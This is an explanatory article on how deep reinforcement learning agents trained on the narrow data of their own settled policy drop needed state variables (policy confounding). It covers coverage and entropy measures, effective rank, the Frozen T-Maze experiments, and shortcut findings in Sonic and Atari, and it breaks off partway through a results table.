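# How state representations fail when an agent trains on the narrow data of its own settled policy

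## What a trained agent sees and what its representation keeps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated building, and after each action receives a number that scores the immediate result. Training adjusts the agent to increase the total of these scores over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns what the agent observes into a choice of action.

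An agent's training data comes from its own behaviour. An agent that acts at random visits many different states, but once it has found a good way to do the task, it repeats that and sees little else. Its network can then lose, or never learn, information that matters only in states the agent rarely visits. Scores stay high until something pushes the agent into those states. The core experiments on this failure date from 2018 to 2024, and one small navigation task is enough to introduce the terms they use.

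### An office robot

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a robot that leaves an office to fetch either coffee or photocopies. A corridor leads straight to the coffee machine, and a longer route reaches it through the printer room.

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the robot's position, the order it has to fill and whatever it is carrying. An action is something the robot can choose to do, such as moving one square or operating a machine. The reward is 1 when the robot returns with the right item and 0 at every other step. The robot chooses actions according to its policy, which gives each action a probability in each state. One errand is an episode, and its sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. Many agents receive only an observation, such as a camera image, which leaves part of the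 state hidden. The usual remedies are to feed the network its last few observations together or to give it a memory, according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025).

An agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a coffee errand, whose only reward is 1 on the last action, takes six actions by the corridor and eleven by the printer room. The returns are then 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

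The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if it takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. A robot might always take the corridor from the office, but carry on to the coffee machine if it found itself in the printer room. For this robot, V(office) is 0.59 and the action value of turning towards the printer room is 0.35. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), so turning towards the printer room has an advantage of −0.24 and taking the corridor has an advantage of zero.

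### Where the training data come from

Two algorithms recur in the experiments, and they differ in how long they keep their data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is on-policy, which means it trains on experience from the policy it is currently improving. Several copies of the agent run that policy for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm estimates each action's advantage, then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions that did better than average and lowering the probability of the others. It then replaces the batch with new data for the next round.

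A clipping rule keeps each round's change small. Once the new probability of an action differs from the old one by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the objective. The rule covers only the states and actions in the batch, and it compares the new policy only with the previous round's. Many small changes can therefore still add up to a policy with almost no randomness left, and the objective does not keep the network's output steady in states missing from the batch. An optional entropy bonus rewards the agent for staying random. Even so, OpenAI's own guide, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, explains that the policy typically becomes less random during training because the updates push it towards rewards it has already found.

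The deep Q-network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) learns action values instead of a policy. It estimates Q(s, a) for every available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state s′. Learning from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping, and it lets an error about a seldom-tried action spread to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

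DQN is off-policy, meaning it can learn from experience that other policies collected, including its own earlier versions. It stores each step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Mnih and colleagues illustrated the reason with an example. If the best action is to move left, an agent without a buffer trains mostly on data from the left-hand side of the screen, and when it starts to prefer moving right, its data shift to the right-hand side. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that disabling replay severely worsened DQN's performance.

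A buffer delays the loss of old experience but doesn't prevent it. The 2013 agent kept the latest million frames of a ten-million-frame run and overwrote the oldest. It explored using an ε-greedy rule, picking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action it rated highest. ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed at 0.1, so by about frame two million the buffer held nothing from the early, mostly random phase. Ten per cent randomness also rarely takes the agent far from its preferred behaviour. With four actions, each non-preferred action has a probability of 0.025, so the agent would reach a place that requires three specific non-preferred actions in a row about once in 64,000 attempts.

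The robot's early wandering brings it into the printer room with both kinds of order. As it discovers the corridor, it stops going through that room on coffee errands. The combination "printer room, coffee ordered" disappears from PPO's batches almost as soon as the policy stops producing it, and from DQN's buffer when the last old entries drop out. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the end point, where an agent that solves its task and has stopped exploring trains only on states along its optimal trajectories. By then the policy has converged, meaning that further training hardly changes it. Its occupancy distribution, the share of time it spends in each state, is concentrated on a few paths. The narrowing is the drop in coverage, the portion of all possible states and actions that the data contain.

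### What the network keeps

A state representation is the part of the information about a state that the network keeps and uses. Suau and colleagues define it formally as a function that retains some of a state's variables and ignores the rest. A representation is meant to leave things out. A driving agent, for example, learns faster if its representation includes the traffic lights and omits the colour of the buildings. But Echchahed and Castro point out that a representation with too little information rules out the optimal policy.

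*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to divide a value network into two parts. All layers but the last turn the state into a list of numbers, the features φ(s). The last layer multiplies these by weights W and adds up the results to give the value V(s) = φ(s)·W. If two states have identical features, no choice of W can give them different values. A robot whose features omit the order must therefore give the printer room the same value whether someone has ordered coffee or copies.

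This omission doesn't make the network's predictions worse on the settled robot's data. Whenever the robot is in the printer room, the order is for copies, so its position already reveals the order. A network that uses the order and one that uses only the position therefore make the same predictions on every training example and have the same training loss. When two rules fit the data equally well, neural networks tend to learn the simpler one.

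*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) models this preference as a search for the shortest description of the data. An ideal learner picks the predictor p that minimises L(p) + N·D(p), where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each example because p predicts imperfectly. The robot's two rules both have D = 0 on the narrow data, so the learner picks the shorter one however large N is. Suppose that checking the order takes 1,000 extra bits to describe, and that ignoring it adds one bit for each example of a coffee errand in the printer room. If such examples make up 1% of the data, the learner prefers the fuller rule once N exceeds 100,000. If they make up one in 10,000, N must exceed ten million, and if there are none, the learner keeps the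 shorter rule for any N.

These figures are illustrative, and the theory is about supervised learning, where a network learns labels from a fixed dataset. Marty and colleagues tested it on images of coloured digits. An agent's data shift while it learns, so the formula can give the direction of the effect but not a usable threshold. That direction suggests that more experience of the same kind will not bring a redundant variable back into the representation.

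Experiments on image networks have shown this preference. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on pictures in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. After training, colour could be read almost perfectly from the inner layers of one standard network. Shape was much harder to read, and in some layers it was harder to read than before training, even though it was just as useful for predicting the label.

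A network may also contain information that its output does not use. In a 2020 experiment, Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, but the networks' answers depended only on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to this task and finds that the strongest components inside the networks do respond to the photograph. A network that still holds a variable presumably needs less new data to start using it than one that has lost it, but a test of behaviour alone cannot show whether the variable is lost or only unused.

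The link between the printer room and an order for copies is a spurious correlation, a regularity that holds in the training data but fails when circumstances change, because neither determines the other. A standard example is a classifier that separates water birds from land birds by looking at the background, which works well until a water bird appears on land. The classifier's correlation was already in the photographs, but the robot created its own by never taking a coffee order through the printer room. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. Relying on such a correlation is harmless, and even efficient, as long as the robot keeps to its routes.

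### New paths, unreachable states and changed environments

Researchers use at least three kinds of test to see what happens when an agent leaves its usual routes, and a failure means something different in each.

The most direct test of the mechanism puts the agent on an unfamiliar path through the same environment. In Suau and colleagues' example, someone blocks the corridor, so the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with copies instead of coffee. The obstacle changes the building, but only to force the robot onto a route that was always open. Suau and colleagues call success on this kind of test out-of-trajectory generalisation. The test involves rarely visited states, which training could have included but the settled policy avoids. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call these off-policy states,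 a term that is easy to confuse with off-policy data.

Witty and colleagues also test agents on unreachable states, which are valid under the environment's rules but which no policy could reach from the training start. In their example grid, every move takes the agent one column to the right, straight or diagonally. An agent that always starts halfway up the left edge can never get to the upper left corner, although it could still reach the goal from that corner. The experimenter has to edit the simulator to run such a test, but can then be certain that the agent has not met the state before, whereas it may have passed through any reachable state while exploring. An agent that used a plain lookup table and had visited every reachable state would pass the test on new paths without generalising at all.

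An environment can change in its rules, its rewards or its appearance. A wet office floor changes the rules, and a request for a glass of water changes the robot's rewards. Witty and colleagues classify changes to the transition rules as a separate problem, transfer learning. An agent that slips on a wet floor may have an excellent representation of the dry one, so its failure is weak evidence about the effects of narrow data.

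The border between the second and third tests depends on what counts as part of the state. Weltevrede and colleagues study a four-room maze whose doorways move between levels. Because the agent's image of the maze shows the doorways, the researchers treat a new layout as a new starting state within one large environment, and therefore as unreachable. Other researchers would call it a new environment.

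### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network performs poorly on old examples after it stops training on them, may be part of the robot's problem. Suau and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn early on that a variable matters, while its behaviour is still varied, and lose this knowledge once its policy has settled. We can check for this by testing copies of the network saved earlier in training. If an earlier copy handles the printer room correctly and the final one does not, the agent forgot. If the agent's policy settled quickly, it may instead never have learned to check the order there.

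Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn. Klein and colleagues measure it by training the used network and a freshly initialised one on the same new targets and comparing the errors that remain. A robot with a narrow representation may do well on this measure, because it may soon learn to check coffee orders if it is sent through the printer room with enough of them. The symptoms also differ, since narrowing leaves performance on the familiar path intact, while loss of plasticity can ruin performance even on a familiar task. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk under unchanging conditions. Its walking improved for about three million steps and then collapsed.

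The two problems can occur together in the network. Klein and colleagues describe feature rank collapse, in which the features come to vary in fewer independent directions and different states can end up with similar features. For the robot, the result would look much like a dropped variable, and if the network had also lost plasticity, new data from the printer room might not repair it. Researchers link the collapse mainly to bootstrapping, and its relation to performance depends on settings such as the learning rate, so a low rank alone is not enough to conclude that narrow data is the cause.

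*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes another related problem, in which agents overfit to their earliest experience and neglect useful evidence that arrives later. Suau and colleagues conjecture that policy confounding is one cause of this bias, with an early policy creating the correlations that the agent overfits to. An agent affected this way would stop improving before it found a good policy.

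## How the narrowing of training data is measured

The office robot's data narrow once it stops carrying coffee orders through the printer room. To measure this narrowing, researchers start from the occupancy distribution over state-action pairs, ρ(s, a), which is the probability of being in state s multiplied by the probability that the policy picks action a there. This distribution depends on the building as well as on the robot's choices. Schweighofer and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a policy's randomness is therefore a poor guide to coverage. For example, an agent that acts at random may never find the door out of the first room.

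### Counts, entropy and the worst ratio

The simplest measure is u, the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset. Dividing u by the number of possible pairs gives the coverage. A pair that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a million times. Entropy also reflects how evenly the pairs occur:

H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s, a) log₂ ρ(s, a)

The sum is over every pair that occurs, and the result is in bits. A set of 2^H equally common pairs has an entropy of H bits, so H is never more than log₂ u.

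The concentrability ratio compares the data with a target distribution d, such as the occupancy distribution of a policy we would like the agent to learn:

C = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the data, and the maximum is the ratio for the pair with the worst shortage. A maximum of 10 means that this pair is ten times rarer in the data than in the target.

If an agent visits all 16 state-action pairs in an environment equally often, its data have an entropy of 4 bits and full coverage. The largest ratio of target to data probability is 1 when the target is uniform. If the agent's policy then settles on four of the pairs and uses them equally, the entropy falls to 2 bits and the coverage to 25%. The largest ratio becomes infinite, because the other 12 pairs each have a probability of 1/16 under the target and zero in the data.

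Replacing 10% of the data with uniform samples gives each favoured pair a probability of 0.9/4 + 0.1/16 ≈ 0.231 and each of the others 0.1/16 = 0.00625. The entropy rises only to about 2.5 bits, but the worst ratio drops from infinity to 10. Coverage returns to 100% if the dataset is large enough. In a batch of 100 steps, each rare pair still has a 53% chance of not appearing, so about six of the 12 would be missing.

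The ratio also depends on the target. If the target is the settled policy's own occupancy distribution, the narrow data have a ratio of 1, the best possible value. This matters in the theory of offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. *A Tutorial* (2025) distinguishes all-policy coverage, which limits the ratio for every policy, from single-policy coverage, which limits it for one policy, usually the best. All-policy coverage is hard to achieve, so many results assume only single-policy coverage. The office robot's data could satisfy that assumption without containing a single coffee order in the printer room. A guarantee based on it covers the return from the usual starting states, so the robot could still fail on any other path.

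Nobody can compute the ratio for the optimal policy exactly, since that policy is unknown. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests training a classifier to distinguish the dataset's pairs from those that a candidate policy produces in a learned simulator. The classifier's output gives an estimated ratio w for each sample, and (Σw)² / Σw² gives the effective sample size, the number of samples from that policy to which the dataset is equivalent. In the 16-pair example, 10,000 samples from the mixed data are equivalent to only about 1,300 from the uniform target. However, the simulator has usually learned from the same dataset, so it is least reliable in the states that dataset lacks.

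### Do the scores predict which algorithms succeed?

Schweighofer and colleagues turned these ideas into two scores for comparing datasets. State-action coverage (SACo) is the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. Their reference was the replay dataset, which holds everything a DQN agent collected while learning. Trajectory quality (TQ) is the average return in the dataset, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy from ordinary training scores 1. They also tried entropy, but the values for different datasets clustered near 1.

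The study covers 150 datasets built in six simple environments and nine algorithms trained on them, with 6,750 runs in all. The results below are averages for three of the environments, with 100,000 samples in each dataset. Expert data come from the converged policy. Behavioural cloning learns only to copy the actions in the data. The algorithms' scores use the same scale as TQ.

| Environment | Dataset | Distinct pairs | DQN | Behavioural cloning |
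|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LavaGap | Expert | 112 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| LavaGap | Random | 1,865 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| LavaGap | Replay | 1,385 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Mountain Car | Expert | 3,396 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Mountain Car | Random | 3,257 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Mountain Car | Replay | 12,465 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Expert | 33,362 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Random | 41,166 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
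| Dynamic Obstacles | Replay | 45,723 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In LavaGap, where the agent must cross a small room through a gap in a strip of lava, the converged policy produced only 112 distinct state-action pairs in 100,000 steps. DQN learned almost nothing from them, although they showed successful behaviour. Across all the environments, DQN and its close relatives needed high state-action coverage (SACo), while behavioural cloning did better when trajectory quality (TQ) was higher. Algorithms that keep the new policy close to the one that generated the data did well when either score was high. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) also reports that offline DQN needs coverage even when the data are nearly optimal.

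Random behaviour doesn't guarantee coverage. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. A random policy hardly leaves the valley, and its data contain no more distinct pairs than the expert's.

Dynamic Obstacles shows more clearly that counting distinct pairs can mislead. The expert data have about four-fifths as many distinct pairs as the random data, yet DQN scored 0.12 when trained on the expert data and 1.00 when trained on the random data. The expert count is probably high because the moving obstacles make almost every observation new, even when the agent repeats the same behaviour. The data still lack examples of what happens when the agent does something else.

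These experiments also give only indirect evidence about representations. Schweighofer and colleagues tested the agents from the usual starting states and reported the best result from any point in training. DQN can fail such a test because it overestimates the value of actions missing from the data, even if its features contain every variable it needs.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) tested both scores on factory scheduling, where an agent assigns jobs to machines. Its random dataset had 7.7 times as many distinct state-action pairs as a dataset from standard dispatching rules. The agent trained on the random data produced schedules 10.7% longer than the best known, compared with 12.3% for the dispatching-rule data and 13.1% for data from a stronger search method. Across the datasets, SACo had a rank correlation of −0.95 with this excess length,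 while TQ had no significant correlation with it.

Scheduling may be a special case, because every schedule takes the same number of steps and each step's reward reflects the final goal. Ending episodes early at random widened the gap for the random dataset to 39%, the worst of the four datasets. Coverage therefore predicts well only where poor behaviour still leads through useful states and receives informative rewards.

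### Continuous states and images

Counting works when states repeat exactly, but joint angles and camera images almost never do. One remedy is to divide each dimension into bins and count the occupied cells, but six dimensions with 50 bins each make 15.6 billion cells. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with a simulated lunar lander. Nearly every state fell into its own cell, so the entropy gave no information beyond the number of occupied cells. Coarser bins would have put very different states into the same cell.

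Nearest-neighbour estimates avoid bins. For each state i, we measure the distance rₖ(i) to its k-th nearest neighbour in the dataset, which is short where the data are dense and long where they are sparse. The entropy estimate is then

Ĥ = (D/n) Σ log rₖ(i) + constant

where n is the number of states, D is the number of dimensions, and the constant depends only on n, k and D. Yang and colleagues compared two datasets that filled the same nine bins equally. The binned entropies were identical, but the nearest-neighbour estimate was about 4.6 bits higher for the dataset whose points were further apart within each bin.

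This estimate depends on the units, so doubling every distance raises it by one bit per dimension even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Yang and colleagues also use a pseudocount, which takes less computation and counts the stored states within a fixed radius. They first rescale each feature by its spread in the data, but an outlier can distort the result. With a radius of 0.1, the points 0 and 1 are not neighbours at first, but adding a point at 100 increases the spread so much that they become neighbours. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a few extreme values can inflate some coverage measures, and that nearest-neighbour estimates are unreliable near the boundary of the state space.

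For images, researchers usually measure distances between features instead of pixels. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes features from networks with random weights and from networks trained to compress images or to recognise altered copies of the same image. These distances can hide a gap in the data when the features omit a variable. If the features omit which errand the robot was given, a coffee errand and a copying errand in the printer room have the same features, and the measurement doesn't show that the coffee errands are missing. The agent's own features are especially risky because they may already have lost that variable.

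A density model, which learns to assign a probability to each observation, is another way to find rare states. It has a similar weakness with images, because the order might be a few pixels on a small display and so may barely affect the probability of the whole picture. Yang and colleagues avoided neural density models because their method checks many states in every episode, and these models would have been too slow.

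### Effective rank

Effective rank is a measure of feature rank collapse. We run N states through the network and stack their feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, show how far the features extend along each independent direction. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the effective rank as the smallest k for which

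(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (sum of all σ) ≥ 1 − δ

δ is usually 0.01, so the effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that make up at least 99% of the total. If the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, the first three make up 99.4%, and the effective rank is 3. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) squares the values first, which would give the same matrix a rank of 2, so ranks from different papers are not always comparable.

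The rank is a property of the network, so it can change while the data stay the same. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, trained many versions of DQN on fixed datasets. Changing the activation function or adding a second training objective could raise the rank without improving performance. Higher rank correlated with better scores in a narrow set of experiments, but the correlation disappeared when they varied the settings more widely. Kumar and colleagues found that the rank still collapsed when they used an Atari dataset that was four times larger and had much broader coverage.

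The measured rank also depends on which states are used to calculate it. The features of a batch with only four distinct states can't have a rank above four in any network. Moalla and colleagues computed ranks on the PPO agent's own latest experience and saw the policy network's rank decline in five of six Atari games and seven of eight simulated robot tasks. Such a decline could occur because the network has started to merge states, because the batch is less varied, or both. Running saved copies of the network on one fixed set of states would separate the two explanations, but the rank still wouldn't show which variable is missing. The robot's features could distinguish hundreds of positions, and so have a high rank, while leaving out the order.

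### Why equal entropy is not enough

Two datasets can have the same entropy and the same number of distinct pairs of location and order, yet only one may teach the robot to check its order. Suppose half of dataset A is coffee orders in the corridor and half is copying orders in the printer room, while dataset B is half coffee orders and half copying orders, all in the printer room. Both contain two of the four possible pairs and have an entropy of 1 bit. A network trained on A can ignore the order because the location reveals it, but a network trained on B has to use the order to choose correctly because the location is always the same.

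Mutual information captures this difference. I(X; Y) is the number of bits of information X provides about Y. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a normalised version, 2I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y)), which runs from 0 when the variables are independent to 1 when each determines the other. The normalised value for location and order is 1 in dataset A and 0 in dataset B.

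Xing and colleagues studied robot arms that learn by imitating demonstrations, so the correlations came from how people had collected the data, not from a converged policy. In one simulated experiment, they increased the number of camera viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. The entropy of the combinations need not change in such a case. If ten equally common tasks are split evenly between two viewpoints, the entropy is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and it stays the same when each task has its own viewpoint. However, the normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint rises from 0.46 to 1.

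A small amount of well-chosen data had the opposite effect. Xing and colleagues trained a real robot arm on one object filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, the arm succeeded 20% of the time. Success on the swapped combinations rose to 75% after they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The added demonstrations didn't include the swapped combinations, but they made viewpoint a less reliable clue to the object. If the four combinations in the new dataset are equally common, the normalised mutual information between object and viewpoint falls from 1 to 0.4.

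To use this measure, we need to know which variables to compare, which is easy for the office robot but much harder for a large collection of images. Xing and colleagues did not identify the particular correlations that robot models exploit in the largest public dataset they examined. A high value shows only that a shortcut is available. To find out whether an agent relies on it, researchers have to test the agent, for example by changing one input and checking whether its action changes, or by starting it in a state that another agent has reached.

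## The Frozen T-Maze: an agent that stops using the signal it needs

Suau and colleagues built a small maze in which they could watch a shortcut form and test whether the agent relied on it. They first described the maze in 2023 and presented a revised paper at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2024, where it won an award for scientific understanding.

The agent starts at the left of the maze, where it sees a green or purple signal. A green goal and a purple goal are at the right-hand end. Reaching the goal that matches the signal earns a reward of 1, and reaching the other one earns −1. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the total reward, so the agent does best by taking a shortest route.

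The agent sees its location at every step but sees the signal only at the start. To give it a memory, Suau and colleagues fed its network the last ten observations. The shortest routes take about eight steps, so on a normal run the signal stays in the network's input until the agent reaches the goal. A lack of memory therefore wouldn't explain why the agent ignored the signal.

The test adds a patch of ice in the middle of the maze. When an agent reaches the ice, it slips from the upper path to the lower one, or from the lower to the upper. The ice changes the environment's rules, but its effect is the same as two moves down or up, which the agent could have made during training. It serves the same purpose as the blocked corridor in the office.

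### How location comes to stand in for the signal

Early in training, the agent moves more or less at random. It reaches the upper path as often after a purple signal as after a green one, so its location doesn't indicate which signal it saw. It has to use the earlier signal to choose the right goal.

The agent then finds the shortest routes. After a green signal, it moves up at the start and follows the upper path to the green goal, and after a purple signal, it moves down and follows the lower path. Its first action now depends on the signal, and its later locations depend on that action, so from the first move onwards its location shows which signal it saw.

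Checking the signal helps less as the agent becomes more likely to be on the side of the maze with the correct goal. Let p be that probability. Near the end, an agent that simply goes to the nearer goal is right with probability p, so its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. An agent that checks the signal gets 1, if we ignore the small loss from crossing over. Checking therefore adds 2(1 − p) to the expected reward. This gain is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.2 when p is 0.9, 0.02 when p is 0.99 and 0 when p is 1.

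The shortcut works only if the two paths share no cells after the start, because in a shared cell the agent's location wouldn't reveal which signal it had seen. Several routes of equal length lead to each goal, so an agent could be optimal even if its paths overlapped, but training happens to produce separate ones.

In effect, the agent stores the signal in its own position. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) describes a related effect in navigation tasks. Agents rewarded only for reaching a goal learned to follow visible paths and, in one environment, to use traces of their own earlier movements. This kind of external memory reduces how much an agent must store internally, but in the maze it fails as soon as something moves the agent to the other path.

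### Markov, minimal and policy-specific representations

To describe the shortcut formally, Suau and colleagues treat the whole history so far as the state, including every location, signal reading and action. A representation Φ groups together states that have the same values for the variables it keeps, and doesn't distinguish between states within a group.

A representation is Markov if it meets two conditions for every state s, action a and next state s′:

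R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

The first condition means that all states in a group give the same reward for the same action. The second means that they lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. If both hold, the dropped variables would not improve any prediction of future rewards, whatever policy the agent follows.

In the maze, the starting signal X₀ and the current location L together meet both conditions. They still do if the latest action is added, but the action is redundant. A representation is minimal if it is Markov and removing any variable would make it non-Markov. The pair (X₀, L) is minimal because the agent needs X₀ to know which goal is rewarded and L to know where it is.

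Most policies visit only some of the possible states, so Suau and colleagues also define a weaker property. A representation is π-Markov if it meets the two conditions in the states that the policy π visits, for the actions that π takes there. It is π-minimal if dropping any of its variables would make it lose this property. Under the optimal policy with separate paths, L alone is π-minimal after the first move.

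Suau and colleagues prove that every policy has a π-Markov representation that needs only variables from a minimal Markov representation, and sometimes not all of them. For example, an agent that never moves needs no variables, because it stays in the same place and gets the same reward at every step. Optimal policies can also need fewer variables, as in the maze, where the optimal policy makes the signal redundant.

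### The reward at the green goal

The definition of policy confounding uses the do-operator, a notation from causal inference. Conditioning on L = "green goal" means looking only at the occasions when the agent is at the green goal, while do(L = "green goal") means putting the agent there regardless of how it would normally have arrived.

Under the optimal policy, the agent reaches the green goal only after a green signal, so the reward there is always 1:

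R^π(L = green goal) = +1

If we put the agent at the green goal ourselves, the signal could have been either colour:

R^π(do(L = green goal)) = +1 after a green signal, −1 after a purple one

If the two signals are equally common, the average reward is ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0. The location predicts a reward of 1 only when the agent got there by following its own policy.

In general, a policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some states and some action, at least one of these holds:

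R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

P^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ P^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

The pair (X₀, L) passes this test. If we set the signal to green and the location to the green goal, the reward is 1 no matter how the agent got there.

In statistics, a confounder is something that influences two variables and so makes one look informative about the other. Here the confounder is the colour of the signal, which determines which goal gives the reward and, through the policy, where the agent goes. If the agent acted at random, the colour would no longer affect where it goes, so its location would no longer predict which goal gives the reward.

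### What Theorem 1 proves and what it leaves open

Theorem 1 shows that policy confounding is behind every saving of this kind. Take a minimal representation Φ* and a π-Markov representation Φ′ that uses only some of Φ*'s variables. Then π must confound Φ′. The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

1. Suppose that π does not confound Φ′. Setting the variables in Φ′ by intervention then gives the same rewards and the same next groups as observing them under π.
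2. An intervention covers every state in a group, including states that π never visits. All the states in a group must therefore give the same reward for the same action, which is the first Markov condition.
3. By the same argument, they must lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, which is the second Markov condition.
4. Φ′ is therefore Markov for every policy. But it has fewer variables than Φ*, and no Markov representation can consist of only part of a minimal one.

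In the maze, the second step fails at the green goal. A representation that keeps only the location groups "green goal after a green signal" with "green goal after a purple signal", but the reward is 1 in the first state and −1 in the second.

The theorem describes which representations would be good enough for a policy, but it doesn't predict which one a network will learn. The pair (X₀, L) is still π-Markov after the agent has settled on its two paths, so a network that goes on using the signal loses nothing. In the 2023 version, Suau and colleagues wrote that an agent may drop redundant variables "if keeping them takes extra 'effort'". This condition is an assumption about training that doesn't follow from the theorem. Neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules makes it plausible. A lookup table has no such tendency, because it stores a separate entry for every state, and it would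 keep the two signals apart even on very narrow data.

The definitions also treat a variable as either kept or dropped, but a network can use a variable strongly in one place and weakly in another. Only experiments can show what happens to the signal during training.

### Clocks, scoreboards and memorised moves

The maze agent stops using a variable it needs. A settled policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful. Suau and colleagues illustrate this with a grid called "Watch the Time", in which the agent has to get from a fixed start to a goal with a reward of 1 while avoiding pink cells, each with a penalty of 0.1. The agent can see its location and the number of steps since the start.

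The rewards and the cells the agent can reach next depend only on its location, so the minimal representation contains only the location. But the grid is deterministic, so an agent that always takes the same route is always in the same cell at step 4 and always reaches the goal at step 10. The step count alone is then π-Markov, and the agent could use it to choose every action. If something delayed the agent by one step, it would make every later turn one cell too early.

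The definition of policy confounding covers this case, but Theorem 1 does not, because the step count is not part of the minimal representation. Under the settled policy, observing "step 10" implies a reward of 1, but an agent at step 10 of another route could be anywhere. A preference for fewer variables also does not determine which representation the network will learn, since each contains just one.

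"Watch the Time" is a worked example, but earlier experiments had found agents that behaved in much the same way. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* and rewarded them for moving right. Maps of the pixels that most affected the agent's choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with background objects such as clouds. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points.

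Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average score on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, compared with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The gain is modest, and the test used new levels instead of new paths through old ones. Still, the result suggests that the agents had relied on the scoreboard even though the screen showed better information.

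A simpler model in the same paper bears on the question that Theorem 1 leaves open. Song and colleagues studied linear controllers whose input has two parts, one that works on every level and one that is specific to the training level. On a single training level, a controller can put weight α on the first part and 1 − α on the second, and every value of α gives the same actions. Training therefore does not favor the solution that carries over to new levels. For a one-step version of the problem, they proved that gradient descent from a random start cannot remove the level-specific part, so the controller keeps some of its random starting weights. In longer versions, the drop in performance on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

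The other early finding is that agents can memorise action sequences. Most Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of test games, were fully deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem with an algorithm they named the Brute. It stores the histories it has tried in a tree and repeats the best one, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It cannot apply what it learned in one history to another.

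They compared it with DQN after 50 million frames, first in the deterministic games and then with "sticky actions", where each step has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The table gives average scores.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
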